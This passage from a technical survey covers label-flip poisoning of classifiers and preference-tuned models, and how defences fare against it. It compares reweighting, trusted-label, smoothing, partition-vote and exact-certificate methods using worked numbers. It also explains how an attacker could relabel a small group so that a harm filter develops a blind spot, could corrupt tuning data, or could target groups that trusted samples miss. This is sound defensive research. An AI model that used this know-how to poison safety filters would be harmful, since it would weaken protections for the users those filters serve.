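In a log-linear model, where the log-odds of the preferred answer are linear in v, swapping the two answers changes the gradient by βv, regardless of what the model has learned so far. Here β is a constant of the training method. The same is true in logistic regression, where a flip always changes the total pull by 1.

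Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, turn this into a defence. They score each comparison by the length of βv, which measures how much damage a flip there could do. Flipping the label reverses v but leaves its length unchanged, so the attacker can't influence the score. If the defender expects at most K flips, one version of the defence deletes the K comparisons with the highest scores. The other gives the comparison ranked r among those K a weight of

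e^(−(K + 1 − r)/τ),

where τ controls how gentle the weighting is. In their main experiment, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000, so the top-ranked comparison had a weight of 0.09 and the one halfway down had a weight of 0.30.

The experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, 30% of them flipped. Yang and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far the trained model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean labels. The divergence is 0 if the two models agree exactly. When the attacker flipped the highest-scoring comparisons, deletion cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and down-weighting cut it to 0.064.

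The defence was much less effective against label flips chosen to steer the model towards a particular target. With a complexity penalty added in every case, divergence fell from 0.130 without the defence to 0.118 with deletion and 0.123 with down-weighting.

Yang and colleagues call the 30% budget a severe stress test. Across three datasets, the versions with a complexity penalty beat ordinary DPO at budgets of 20% to 30%. At smaller budgets, the lost information and the extra penalty could do more harm than the attack. The attacks that *SAFER* cites used budgets of less than 1%.

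This defence doesn't use losses to set its weights, so, unlike DRFit, it won't miss a false label just because the model fits that label well. But it also removes correct labels. It removes the comparisons whose two answers differ most, and these may include the clearest contrasts between a dangerous answer and a safe one.

### Measuring what the average hides

Suppose a filter passes 99% of harmless texts and catches 95% of each kind of harmful text. The table shows what happens if the filter starts to miss one kind completely, using test data with the same mix as the running example.

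| Measure | No blind spot | Misses all 400 investment advertisements | Misses all 50 coded threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 98.9% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Recall on all harm | 95% | 82% | 93% |
| Recall on the affected kind | 95% | 0% | 0% |

Recall measured across all harm can reveal a large blind spot, but the drop caused by a small one could look like ordinary variation. The defender therefore needs to measure recall separately for each kind of harm. The defender also needs false-alarm rates for different kinds of harmless text, because an attacker may want to get a competitor's messages blocked.

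Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is a useful summary. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports it for a dataset of land and water birds, with wrong labels concentrated on birds photographed against an unusual background. At 30% noise, the worst-group accuracy of two loss-based methods fell from about 90% to just over 52%. One of them, Group DRO, gives more weight to groups with high losses, the opposite of DRFit's approach, so reversing the direction of the weighting doesn't solve the problem either.

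DRFit also allows a check without test data. For each group of similar texts, the defender can compare the total weight with the number of texts. The 50 coded threats would stand out because their weights would total only about 4. If an attacker had relabelled 240 of the 400 investment advertisements, the defender would find 240 texts labelled "harmless" with normal weights and 160 near-identical texts labelled "harmful" with very low weights. Someone would still have to read the texts to determine which labels were right.

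Per-group measures are reliable only if the test labels are. If the same source labelled the test data, 60% of the investment advertisements there might also carry the label "harmless". A filter that let through every advertisement in the group would then score 60% on it, and one that blocked them all would score 40%.

Honest labelling errors can also distort the figures, by making a classifier seem to miss harmful prompts that are actually harmless. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that, when the developers of a guard model reviewed harmful prompts it had apparently missed, they judged 77% to be harmless and mislabelled in the benchmark. They were judging their own product by their own rules, so the true share may be lower.

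The test set also needs enough examples from small groups. If a filter catches all 30 coded threats in a test, its true miss rate for such threats could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. If the test has five coded threats and the filter catches them all, the miss rate could be as high as 45%.

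## Does a small set of trusted labels solve the problem?

A few hundred labels that the attacker can't tamper with can show which of two contradictory sets of labels is right, but only for the kinds of text they cover. A random sample of that size often contains no examples of a rare kind of text.

### What DRFit already takes on trust

DRFit needs some trusted labels even without an attack. Zetterqvist and colleagues chose α and λ by trying different values on separate validation data, and in at least one experiment most of the validation labels must have been correct. On the ten CIFAR-10 classes, DRFit's predictions matched 79% of the validation labels but only 54% of the training labels, 40% of which were wrong.

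Clean labels also help estimate the class constants ρ_k, though DRFit beat standard regularisation even with every ρ_k set to 1. Zetterqvist and colleagues left open how sensitive the method is to errors in ρ_k, which matters for a rare class. In the running example, a random sample of 1,000 checked texts would contain about 30 harmful ones, giving a 95% range of about 1.9% to 4.1% for the estimated share of harmful texts. With uniform random label errors of 2%, ρ for the class "harmful" should be 0.61, but an estimate from this sample could easily be 0.4 or 0.8.

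They also suggest training once with every ρ_k set to 1 and estimating the noise from the resulting weights. This needs no clean labels, but an attacker who distorts the weights in that first run also distorts the estimate.

Poisoned tuning data would let the attacker influence the choice of penalties. In the toy case with 240 of the 400 investment advertisements relabelled, a λ above about 7.4 kept the filter from learning the false rule. If the tuning data come from the same source and contain the same false majority, a λ below this threshold scores better on the advertisements than one above it, so tuning would favour the smaller λ, as the attacker wants. With correct tuning labels, the larger λ would score better on the advertisements, but they are only 0.4% of the data, so tuning for overall accuracy would pick it only if it lowered accuracy elsewhere by less than 0.4 percentage points.

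Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who accounts for how the defender tunes the model. The defender chooses the complexity penalty to minimise the loss on a small trusted set, while the attacker designs poisoned examples to maximise the same loss. A high fixed penalty hurt accuracy when there was no attack, and a low one left the model vulnerable to poisoning. Tuning on the trusted set avoided both problems, and the chosen penalty grew as the attacker added more poison. Cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the training data into a part for fitting and a part for testing, can't replace the trusted set because every split contains poison. Their attacker controls the features as well as the labels and tries to raise overall error, so the results are only weak evidence about blind spots.

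### Weights from trusted gradients

Trusted labels can do more if they are used to set the weight of each training example directly. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) argues that the problem is ill-defined without them. Methods for wrong labels favour examples with low losses, while methods for rare classes favour examples with high losses, and the suspect data alone can't show which is appropriate.

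Their method recomputes the weights at every training step:

1. Take a batch of training examples and give each one an adjustable weight ε_i, initially zero.
2. Work out how the model's parameters would change in a trial step that used these weights.
3. Calculate how the loss on the trusted examples after the trial step would respond to a small increase in each ε_i.
4. Give a weight of zero to any example whose increase would raise the trusted loss. Weight the others in proportion to how much they would lower it.
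5. Scale the weights to add up to one, and take the real step with them.

If g_i is the gradient of the loss on training example i and g_T is the average gradient on the trusted examples, the third and fourth steps amount to

ω_i ∝ max(0, g_i · g_T).

An example gets weight only if the parameter update it produces would also improve performance on the trusted set. Training with this reweighting takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

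In logistic regression, the product of two examples' gradients is the overlap between their features multiplied by the strengths of their pulls on the score, with a minus sign if they pull in opposite directions. Suppose the filter has learned the false proportions and gives each advertisement a 40% chance of being harmful. A trusted advertisement labelled "harmful" then pulls towards "harmful" with a strength of 0.6. The 160 correctly labelled training copies pull the same way with the same strength, so their products with the trusted example are positive (0.36 times the overlap). The 240 falsely labelled copies pull the other way with a strength of 0.4, so their products are negative (−0.24 times the overlap) and their weights are zero. If the filter fits the other trusted texts well, their gradients are small and barely affect this result.

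A single trusted advertisement can reverse the outcome under DRFit, which gave almost no weight to the correct labels in this group. It also distinguishes between the two possible truths, because they give that advertisement different labels.

Without a trusted advertisement, the weights depend on what the advertisements have in common with other trusted texts. Suppose the trusted set contains 20 legitimate marketing messages, each pulling towards "harmless" with a strength of 0.1, and five frauds of other kinds, each pulling towards "harmful" with a strength of 0.2. If all 25 overlap equally with the advertisements, the total pull is 2 towards "harmless" and 1 towards "harmful", so the method drops all 160 correct labels and keeps the 240 false ones.

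Ren and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, training never increases the loss on the trusted set. This is reassuring about the kinds of text in that set, but it puts no limit on the error for a group missing from it.

### Random weights do nearly as well

Ren and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and kept 1,000 images with clean labels. They also tried a baseline that gives the examples random weights in each batch, about half of them zero. The table shows test accuracy as a percentage.

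| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.0 | 50.7 |
| Random weights | 86.1 | 58.0 |
| Random weights, then further training on the clean images | 86.6 | 58.5 |
| Weights from trusted gradients | 86.9 | 61.3 |

On CIFAR-10, random weights provide nearly all the improvement, presumably because they make memorisation harder. So a good result against uniform errors is weak evidence that a method has identified the incorrect labels.

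A harder test changed 40% of the labels to a single class and provided only ten clean images per class. On CIFAR-10, random weights gave 69.5% accuracy, and weights based on the trusted gradients gave 86.7%. But ordinary training, stopped early and then continued on the same 100 clean images, reached 85.2%. Reweighting's advantage over this simpler method was larger on CIFAR-100 (59.3% against 55.2%).

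Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped by only about two points when the method had 15 clean images in total, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. That is encouraging for a defender with few trusted labels, but the label errors in this test followed the same rule throughout each class, so any clean image of a truck helps to expose false labels on every kind of truck. If an attacker relabels only one kind of truck, a clean image of another kind may not help.

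### Learning which losses to trust

*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) uses the trusted set to learn one weighting rule for all examples instead of a separate weight for each. A small network with one hidden layer takes an example's loss and returns a weight between 0 and 1. Training raises the weight for a given loss if examples with that loss tend to have gradients that agree with the gradient on the trusted set, and lowers it if they tend to disagree.

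Meta-Weight-Net's learned weights fell as the loss rose when labels were wrong at random, but increased with the loss when some classes were rare. On a million clothing photographs with labels taken from sellers' descriptions, the weights first rose with the loss and then fell, so moderately difficult examples counted most. DRFit could not learn either of the last two patterns, because its weights always fall as the loss rises. With 40% uniform label errors and 1,000 clean images, Meta-Weight-Net reached 89.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 67.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 86.9% and 60.8% for the method of Ren and colleagues in the same tests.

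The general rule handles a blind spot worse, though, because it always gives two examples with the same loss the same weight. In the advertisements, the false labels have a loss of 0.51 and the true ones 0.92. To favour the true ones, the curve would have to give more weight to every example in the dataset with a loss near 0.92, and most of those may be real mistakes. A few trusted advertisements would hardly change a curve that sets the weights for 100,000 texts.

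The curve can fail even for random errors if they differ between classes. In *CMW-Net*, Shu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) found that the losses of correct and wrong labels nearly overlapped when 40% of labels were wrong in a class-dependent way. In that case, Meta-Weight-Net learned to give more weight to examples with high losses. CMW-Net adds class size as a second input, so small and large classes can have different curves. A harm filter could then treat the labels "harmful" and "harmless" differently, but it still couldn't distinguish the advertisements from other texts with the same label and loss.

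### How often a random sample misses a group

If a group makes up a share q of the data, the probability that m randomly chosen examples include none of it is

(1 − q)^m ≈ e^(−qm).

| Group | 100 trusted texts | 1,000 trusted texts | 5,000 trusted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 investment advertisements (0.4%) | 67% | 2% | practically 0 |
| A group of 100 texts (0.1%) | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 50 coded threats (0.05%) | 95% | 61% | 8% |

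To be 95% sure of including at least one example, the defender needs about 3/q texts, which is 750 for the advertisements and 6,000 for the coded threats.

An attacker can choose which group of texts to target. If the data contain 50 groups of 100 texts each, a trusted set of 1,000 texts will miss about 18 of the groups. An attacker who learns which texts are in the set can target a group it misses, and an attacker who picks a group at random still has a 37% chance of hitting one. Choosing which texts to check only after the labels arrive at least prevents the attacker from knowing which groups the set will miss.

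Sampling more heavily from the small class helps against some attacks. After the attacker has relabelled 240 advertisements, 160 of the 2,760 texts still labelled "harmful" are advertisements. A random check of 100 texts with that label would contain at least one of them more than 99% of the time. But an attacker with a slightly larger budget could relabel all 400 advertisements, and the defender would then have to find them among more than 97,000 texts labelled "harmless".

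### Targeted flips with a very small trusted set

In *FR-Train*, Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested the method of Ren and colleagues against labels chosen by an attacker. They generated 2,000 artificial examples with two features and divided them into two groups by a sensitive attribute, such as sex. The attacker flipped up to 10% of the training labels, all in one group, choosing the flips that most reduced accuracy. Without a defence, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 88.5% to 81.9%.

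The table shows how the defence did with trusted sets of different sizes. The last column is the ratio of the two groups' rates of positive predictions, which is 1 when the rates are equal.

| Trusted set, as a share of the training data | Number of trusted examples | Accuracy | Ratio between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | up to 200 | 86.9% | 0.40 |
| 5% | up to 100 | 85.2% | 0.38 |
| 0.5% | up to 10 | 83.0% | 0.29 |
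| 0.1% | up to 2 | 71.4% | 0.10 |
| No defence | none | 81.9% | 0.45 |

The method recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy with the largest trusted set, but it did much worse than no defence with the smallest, because at most two examples determined every weight. The number of trusted examples probably matters more here than their share of the data. In the running example, 0.1% would be 100 texts, which is a more reasonable basis for setting weights but would still miss most small groups.

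This case favours the defender because the attacked group was large enough that even a modest random sample would include it, and the attacker chose which labels to flip without considering the trusted gradients.

Roh and colleagues' method, FR-Train, instead uses the trusted set to train a second network. This network learns to distinguish trusted examples with their true labels from training examples with the classifier's predictions, and the classifier learns to make the two indistinguishable. The defender can set how much making them indistinguishable counts in the classifier's training. With the 0.1% trusted set, lowering that setting from 0.4 to 0.1 avoided most of the harm. Ren and colleagues' method has no such setting, but a defender could blend its weights with equal weights when the trusted set is tiny.

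### A few verified examples among many untrusted ones

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives a theory of how much a few trusted examples can help. It assumes that a share β of the data is genuine and that an adversary can choose the rest freely. If β is one half or less, the fake data can look as plausible as the genuine data, so no learner can reliably give one right answer. A learner may still be able to produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is nearly right, because fake data similar to the genuine data do little harm, while fake data that pull the answer far away form a separate cluster.

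A few verified examples can then be enough to identify the right answer in the list of candidates. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In some settings one verified example is enough, because the untrusted data have already narrowed down the possible parameters.

In this scheme, a verified example helps only if the candidate filters treat it differently. The investment advertisements seem to fit the scheme well, since one candidate blocks them and the other lets them through. But these two filters agree on 99.6% of texts, so the defender would have to verify 250 random texts on average to find one that separates them. In the theory, a filter that is wrong on only 0.4% of texts may already count as nearly right.

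The theorems also say little about classifiers. Their error bound is proportional to

S × R / √β,

where S measures how much the gradients of genuine examples vary in any one direction and R is the largest parameter size allowed. This gives good results for estimating an average. For a linear classifier, Charikar and colleagues call the bound "essentially vacuous", since a model with all its parameters at zero already has a loss of only 0.69. The bound also doesn't shrink to zero as β approaches 1. A defender who expects 1% of labels to be false therefore gets no useful guarantee from it, although the idea of using trusted labels to choose between candidates still applies.

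### What trusted labels cost

Companies that use cheap labels because they can't afford careful ones for all their data can probably still afford a small trusted set for simple questions, judging by the prices in the FR-Train study. Roh and colleagues paid crowd workers 3 cents per answer, filtered out those who did badly on test questions, and averaged up to 11 answers per example. At 11 answers per example, 1,000 trusted labels would cost about $330, and relabelling all 100,000 texts would cost about $33,000.

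These workers were guessing whether a person earned more than $50,000 or would reoffend. Recognising a coded threat takes more expertise, and people often disagree about difficult cases, as Ferrao and colleagues found with prompts for guard models. Crowd work is also one way attackers can supply labels.

The trusted set can contain some errors if they are random. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested Meta-Weight-Net on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training labels flipped at random. Accuracy was 91.2% with 100 clean trusted images, 81.8% when 20 of the 100 had wrong labels, and 70.0% without the defence. An attacker would need far fewer errors to protect a blind spot. If the trusted set contains only one investment advertisement and its label is false, the method of Ren and colleagues will reject the correct labels for investment advertisements.

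Zeng and colleagues also found that people were better than existing automatic tools at spotting changed labels, though they still missed some. Their tool, META-SIFT, automatically selects a clean subset of the suspect data, and it selected no poisoned examples in their tests against a wide range of attacks. It relies on poisoned data looking different from clean data. If an attacker has made two versions of the correct labels equally plausible, no subset selected from the same labels can show which version is right.

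### Choosing what to check

A defender can learn more from the same number of checks by choosing which texts to check. Suppose the company sorts its 100,000 texts into 200 clusters, using features learned without the labels, and checks five texts from each. If a group of 100 similar texts forms its own cluster, the company is certain to check five of them, whereas 1,000 random checks would miss the group 37% of the time. But if the group is part of a cluster of 500, the five checks miss it 33% of the time, hardly better than random sampling.

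When near-identical texts carry different labels and DRFit gives those with one label much lower weights, a person should also read a few of them. This would expose the attack on 240 of the 400 advertisements, but not one that relabelled all 400. To find that attack, the company would have to check texts labelled "harmless", perhaps starting with those that resemble the kinds of harm it most needs to catch.

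The false labels found in such checks are also useful. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a cleaning method that starts from a small verified set of both clean and poisoned examples, and points out that existing defences use only the clean ones. A confirmed false label on one investment advertisement makes the same label suspect on all the others. In a case this clear, the company can correct the whole group's labels without learning any weights.

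A trusted set chosen in this way no longer has the same mix of texts as the real data. If a tenth of the set is investment advertisements, the method of Ren and colleagues will favour training examples that help the model classify those advertisements, possibly at the expense of other texts. The company would also get the wrong class proportions if it used the set to estimate ρ_k. It therefore needs either a separate random sample for tuning or a record of how heavily it sampled each group, which it can use to correct for the difference.

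## Which defences come with a guarantee, and can reweighting be added to them?

Some defences come with a certificate, which is a proof that a particular prediction would stay the same whichever labels an attacker flipped, up to a stated number. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the defence, the data and every setting. DRFit has no certificate of its own, but a defender can run it inside a voting scheme that has one.

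### What a certificate proves

Let f(y, x) be the answer for an input x from a model trained on the labels y. A certificate for r flips proves that

f(y′, x) = f(y, x)

for every list of labels y′ that differs from y in at most r places.

The certificate still works if the recorded labels y are already poisoned. If the attacker flipped at most r labels, the correct labels are one of the lists y′, so a model trained on them would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, since models make mistakes on clean data too. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at r flips, the share of test inputs whose answer is both correct and certified for r flips. They usually let the attacker choose a different set of flips for each test input.

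When either of two labellings could be true, a method that gives the right answer for each can certify only a limited number of flips. Suppose a method blocks the 400 investment advertisements if all their labels are "harmful" and passes them if all are "harmless". These two datasets are 400 flips apart, so the numbers of flips certified for the two answers must add up to less than 400. The method can therefore certify at most 199 flips in at least one of the cases.

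### Smoothing over random label flips

In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) protect a classifier by randomly flipping training labels. In principle, the defender flips each label with probability q, trains a model, records its prediction for an input x, and repeats this many times. The final prediction is the one most of the models give.

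If two lists of labels differ in only a few places, their randomly flipped versions look much alike. A large enough majority under one list must therefore also be a majority under the other. With two classes, if a share p of the models gives the winning answer, it withstands r flips as long as

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))].

At q = 0.3, certifying 20 flips requires a majority so large that fewer than one model in three million disagrees. Nobody could train enough models to check this, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier fitted by least squares, whose score for x is a weighted sum of the training labels. This lets them bound the probability of disagreement with a formula, without random sampling. The classifier works on fixed features learned without the suspect labels.

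On 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, an attacker with at most 23 flips could change an undefended model's answer for more than 99% of test images. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against the same number of flips. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels. More noise lowers the majority needed for a certificate but makes the models disagree more, so the noise parameter q needs tuning.

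DRFit seems a natural partner for this method, since the added errors are exactly the kind it handles well. But its weights depend on the labels, so its score is no longer a simple weighted sum of them and the formula doesn't apply. The defender would have to train many models instead. If 1,000 DRFit models with q = 0.3 all agreed, they would establish with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.993, which certifies five flips, or about ten with a tighter bound that Rosenfeld and colleagues describe. (Weights computed from the features alone, in the spirit of soft outlier removal, would keep the formula valid.)

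### One flip, one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gets larger certificates from a simpler idea. Its method for label poisoning, SS-DPA, sorts the training examples by content, ignoring the labels, and assigns them in turn to k groups. It trains one model on the labels in each group, and the models vote. Every model can use features learned from the whole dataset without labels, because a label poisoner can't change those features. One flipped label affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote.

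Suppose 250 models vote on a CIFAR-10 image, 170 for "truck" and 80 for "deer". Each flipped label can move at most one vote from "truck" to "deer", so it cuts the lead of 90 by at most two. "Truck" still leads after 44 flips, but 45 could produce a tie. The prediction therefore withstands 45 flips if the fixed class order used to break ties favours "truck", and 44 otherwise. Either number is about 0.09% of the 50,000 labels.

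The label-only backdoor in the tests by Dey and Islam flipped 3% of the labels, or 1,500. A vote of 250 models could certify only about 125 flips, even if it were unanimous. Certifying 1,500 would take at least 3,000 models, each with about 17 labelled images. The backdoor might still fail against 250 models, because a certificate guarantees safety up to a given number of flips, and an attacker may need many more to succeed.

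The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10. The training times are totals for one graphics processor and exclude the time needed to learn the features.

| Models | Labels per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Flips at which certified accuracy is 50% | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 | 47 minutes |
| 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 | 1.8 hours |
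| 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 5.5 hours |

When 250 models vote, at least 249 choose the right answer for about half of the test images, so an image with a vote of 170 to 80 is one of the harder ones. Much of the models' accuracy comes from the features. In a version of the method that defends against attackers who can also change the images, each model learned from scratch on about 200 images and was only 35% accurate.

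When the classes are easy to tell apart, certificates can cover far more flipped labels. On handwritten ones and sevens, a specialised version of SS-DPA classified 95.5% of test images correctly and certified all of those predictions against 5,952 flips, almost half of the 13,007 training labels.

Voting also protects against backdoors. The guarantee covers test inputs with a trigger, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023).

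### Running DRFit inside each group

Levine and Feizi's proof covers any learner that always produces the same model from the same inputs. DRFit qualifies if the defender fixes the order of the examples and the random seed. If an attacker flips a label in group 17, the other 249 groups keep the same texts, labels, features and settings, so DRFit produces the same 249 models, with the same votes. In group 17, the flip might cause DRFit to give all the correct labels low weight, but the proof already assumes that one flip can change a model's vote.

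The proof fails if information about the suspect labels passes between groups, which could easily happen during tuning. If the company chooses α and λ by their accuracy on suspect validation labels, one flipped label might change the settings for all 250 models. To avoid this, the company can set α, λ, the burn-in period and the class constants ρ_k in advance, tune them on a trusted set, or tune them separately in each group using only that group's labels. Comparing weights across groups to decide which examples to drop would also break the proof. As stated, the proof also assumes that no text appears twice, so a company with many identical spam messages should merge them first.

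However, the models can share a trusted set. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the theorem in which every group may use data that the attacker can't touch. Weights based on trusted gradients, as in the method of Ren and colleagues, would fit into the scheme too. But with 250 groups and 1,000 trusted texts, each model would have 1,000 trusted labels and only 400 suspect ones, so the suspect labels might add little.

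Reweighting could enlarge the certificates by making the individual models more accurate. Each vote that moves from the runner-up to the winning class adds one flip to the certificate, so widening a vote from 170–80 to 180–70 raises the certificate from about 45 flips to about 55. None of these papers tested DRFit or RRM in this role, but Gosch and colleagues greatly improved accuracy by adding a different method within each group. They classified the nodes of networks, such as papers linked by citations, where labels are scarce. On one network, a vote of 80 models was about 40% accurate, compared with 79% for a single model trained on all the labels. They then added labels within each group, first by spreading its few labels along the links and then by treating its model's most confident predictions as correct. This typically raised the vote's accuracy to between 70% and 80%, and the certificates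 remained valid.

Spreading the labels first generally worked best, because a group with about ten labels is too small to train a model with reliable predictions. DRFit has the same difficulty, since it needs a reasonable model before its losses are informative. In the running example, with 2% uniform random errors, each of 250 groups would have about 20 texts labelled "harmful", eight of them wrongly, and DRFit would have to identify the wrong ones by comparing 20 losses.

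Accuracy drops most on rare kinds of harm. At most 50 of the 250 models would have a coded threat in their training data. If the others can't detect coded threats from their resemblance to other harm, at least 200 models vote "harmless". The filter then lets the threats through, and the certificate guarantees that up to about 75 label flips wouldn't change that wrong result.

A company could instead block any text that at least 38 models, or 15%, classify as harmful. The same proof covers this rule. A harmful text with 170 votes would then withstand 132 flips, but a harmless text with ten votes against it would withstand only 27. If 50 models each had one coded threat in their training data and learned from it, their votes could also be enough to block similar threats. But DRFit would make this less likely by giving each model's one example very little weight.

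### Exact certificates

Partition and vote can certify fewer label flips than a prediction withstands, because it assumes that one flip always changes a model's vote. An exact certificate gives the true number. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) derived the first exact certificates for neural networks in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*.

They use the fact that an extremely wide network, trained with a suitable loss, behaves like a support vector machine. With labels y_i of 1 or −1, its score for a test input t is

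Σ_i a_i y_i K(x_i, t),

where K measures how strongly training on one example affects the output for another, and training sets the coefficients a_i. Flipping a label changes y_i and, after retraining, the coefficients as well. This is the attacker's two-level problem, but here the inner problem is convex. Sabanayagam and colleagues replace it with the equations that any solution must satisfy, then turn everything into a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. A standard solver can find the most damaging flips exactly.

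The program is NP-hard, so the method works for a few hundred labels at most. In one two-class test with 20 labels, the attacker had to use the same flips against all the test inputs, and 86% of an ordinary graph network's predictions stayed the same with one flip, 56% with two and 47% with three. With four flips shared across all inputs, more than 40% of predictions were safe for several networks, but no prediction of any tested network was safe when the attacker could choose a different set of four for each input. An attacker who wants to create a blind spot targets few inputs, so the certificates for individual inputs are more relevant.

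*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) made the calculation fast enough for CIFAR-10. It showed that a strong enough complexity penalty makes all the coefficients a_i equal, whatever the labels are. The attacker then does best by flipping the labels that contribute most to the score, largest first, until the score changes sign. If the contributions are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, the score is 1.5. Flipping the first label lowers it to 0.3 and flipping the second as well lowers it to −0.7, so the prediction withstands exactly one flip.

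This certificate is easy to compute because retraining no longer changes how much influence each example has. DRFit deliberately changes that influence, so the certificate can't be computed the same way for it.

On CIFAR-10, the method certified some correct predictions against 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Levine and Feizi's vote of 1,000 models cannot certify a prediction against more than 500 flips. The certificates hold strictly only for infinitely wide networks, and for real networks they are approximations that improve with width.

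Mohgaonkar and colleagues also improved the certificates for voting. They compute how many label flips each model withstands, then find the fewest flips that could change the outcome. In the vote of 170 to 80, if changing the vote of any of the 170 "truck" models took at least three flips, an attacker would need about 135 flips instead of 45.

With these certificates, a few large groups can be better than many small ones. In one setting on CIFAR-10, ten groups withstood a median of 219 flips and 1,000 groups withstood 173. These medians aren't comparable with Levine and Feizi's 392, because they cover only correctly classified images and a different kind of model. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had a much higher certified accuracy than a vote of models of the same kind. A defender who runs DRFit in each group can't benefit from this, because nobody can yet compute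 how many flips a DRFit model withstands. The defender has to assume that one flip is enough to change a group's vote. That assumption favours many small groups, which give each DRFit model few examples to learn from.

### FLORAL trains against simulated flips

FLORAL, the method of Bal and colleagues, is a defence designed for chosen labels, but it has no certificate. It treats training as a game between a support vector machine and a simulated attacker. Given the current labels ỹ, the model looks for coefficients that minimise

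½ Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j ỹ_i ỹ_j K(x_i, x_j) − Σ_i a_i

with every a_i between 0 and a fixed limit C, and Σ_i a_i ỹ_i = 0. The attacker wants to flip the labels with the largest coefficients, because those examples do most to determine the boundary.

In each round, the simulated attacker flips the labels of a random half of the examples with the largest coefficients. The model then takes one training step on the altered labels and moves its coefficients back within the limits. Each round starts from the original labels, so the flips don't accumulate.

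Bal and colleagues make the simulated attacker target influential examples, including the borderline ones that DRFit handles poorly, because simply maximising the model's loss would produce blatant flips far from the boundary. They prove that training converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium of the game, but this doesn't limit how many predictions a real attacker could change.

The table shows final test accuracy in per cent. "Half-moons" is an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. For film reviews, both support vector machines used features from the language model RoBERTa, and the last column shows RoBERTa's own accuracy.

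| Data and share of labels flipped | FLORAL | Ordinary support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons, 10% | 90.7 | 90.0 | 85.5 |
| Half-moons, 20% | 86.5 | 77.1 | 78.7 |
| Half-moons, 25% | 76.8 | 71.7 | 64.7 |
| Film reviews, 10% | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.3 |
| Film reviews, 25% | 89.0 | 88.9 | 86.1 |
| Film reviews, 40% | 86.4 | 85.8 | 77.2 |

On film reviews, FLORAL beats RoBERTa by nine points when 40% of the labels are wrong. Nearly all of that gain comes from using a support vector machine, and the simulated attacks add about half a point. On the half-moons dataset, the simulated attacks help much more, and FLORAL reversed 25% to 35% of the attacker's label flips during training.

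With 25% of the labels flipped on ones and sevens, FLORAL reached 83.0% accuracy and an ordinary support vector machine 74.1%, but the flips in this test came from the same procedure that FLORAL trains against. FLORAL also did well against three attacks from earlier research, though for one of them the relabelling method of Paudice and colleagues was slightly better at the highest flip rate (90.6% to 90.3%).

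The defender also has to choose how many labels the simulated attacker may flip. A large number helped when the data were heavily poisoned and hurt when they were clean. For the half-moons dataset, Bal and colleagues report the best setting at each level of poisoning, but a real defender doesn't know how many labels the attacker can flip. The tests measured overall accuracy, so they provide little evidence about a blind spot created with 0.2% of the labels.

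FLORAL can gain a certificate in the same way as DRFit. With a fixed random seed, it always produces the same model from the same labels, so a defender could train one FLORAL model per group and combine their predictions by vote.

### The price in accuracy and computation

| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 94.5% on ones and sevens, against 99.1% for an undefended network | Close to that of an ordinary linear classifier |
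| Partition and vote | 89.0% on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 models, 90.9% with 50 | One training run per group, and every model must vote on every input |
| Exact certificate, general version | That of a very wide network | Feasible for a few hundred labels at most |
| Exact certificate, strong complexity penalty | Can be lower, because the penalty limits how well the model fits | Fast enough for 50,000 labels |
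| FLORAL | 96.6% on half-moons, against 96.8% for an ordinary support vector machine | 500 to 1,000 rounds, with a similarity for every pair of training examples |

Bal and colleagues compared FLORAL with label smoothing on the task of distinguishing the digits one and seven. With 10% of the labels flipped, FLORAL was 97.8% accurate and the best smoothed classifier was 86.8% accurate. Much of this gap comes from the linear model that makes the smoothing certificate computable, so a defender who wants that certificate may have to accept a less accurate classifier even under attack.

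Training the DRFit models for a vote need not take much more compute than training a single model, because the 250 groups together contain the same 100,000 texts and the company can compute the features once and share them across groups. Tuning takes more compute if α and λ have to be chosen separately for each group. Trying ten combinations in each group would take 2,500 short training runs, whereas settings chosen once on a trusted set would need only 250 after that choice.
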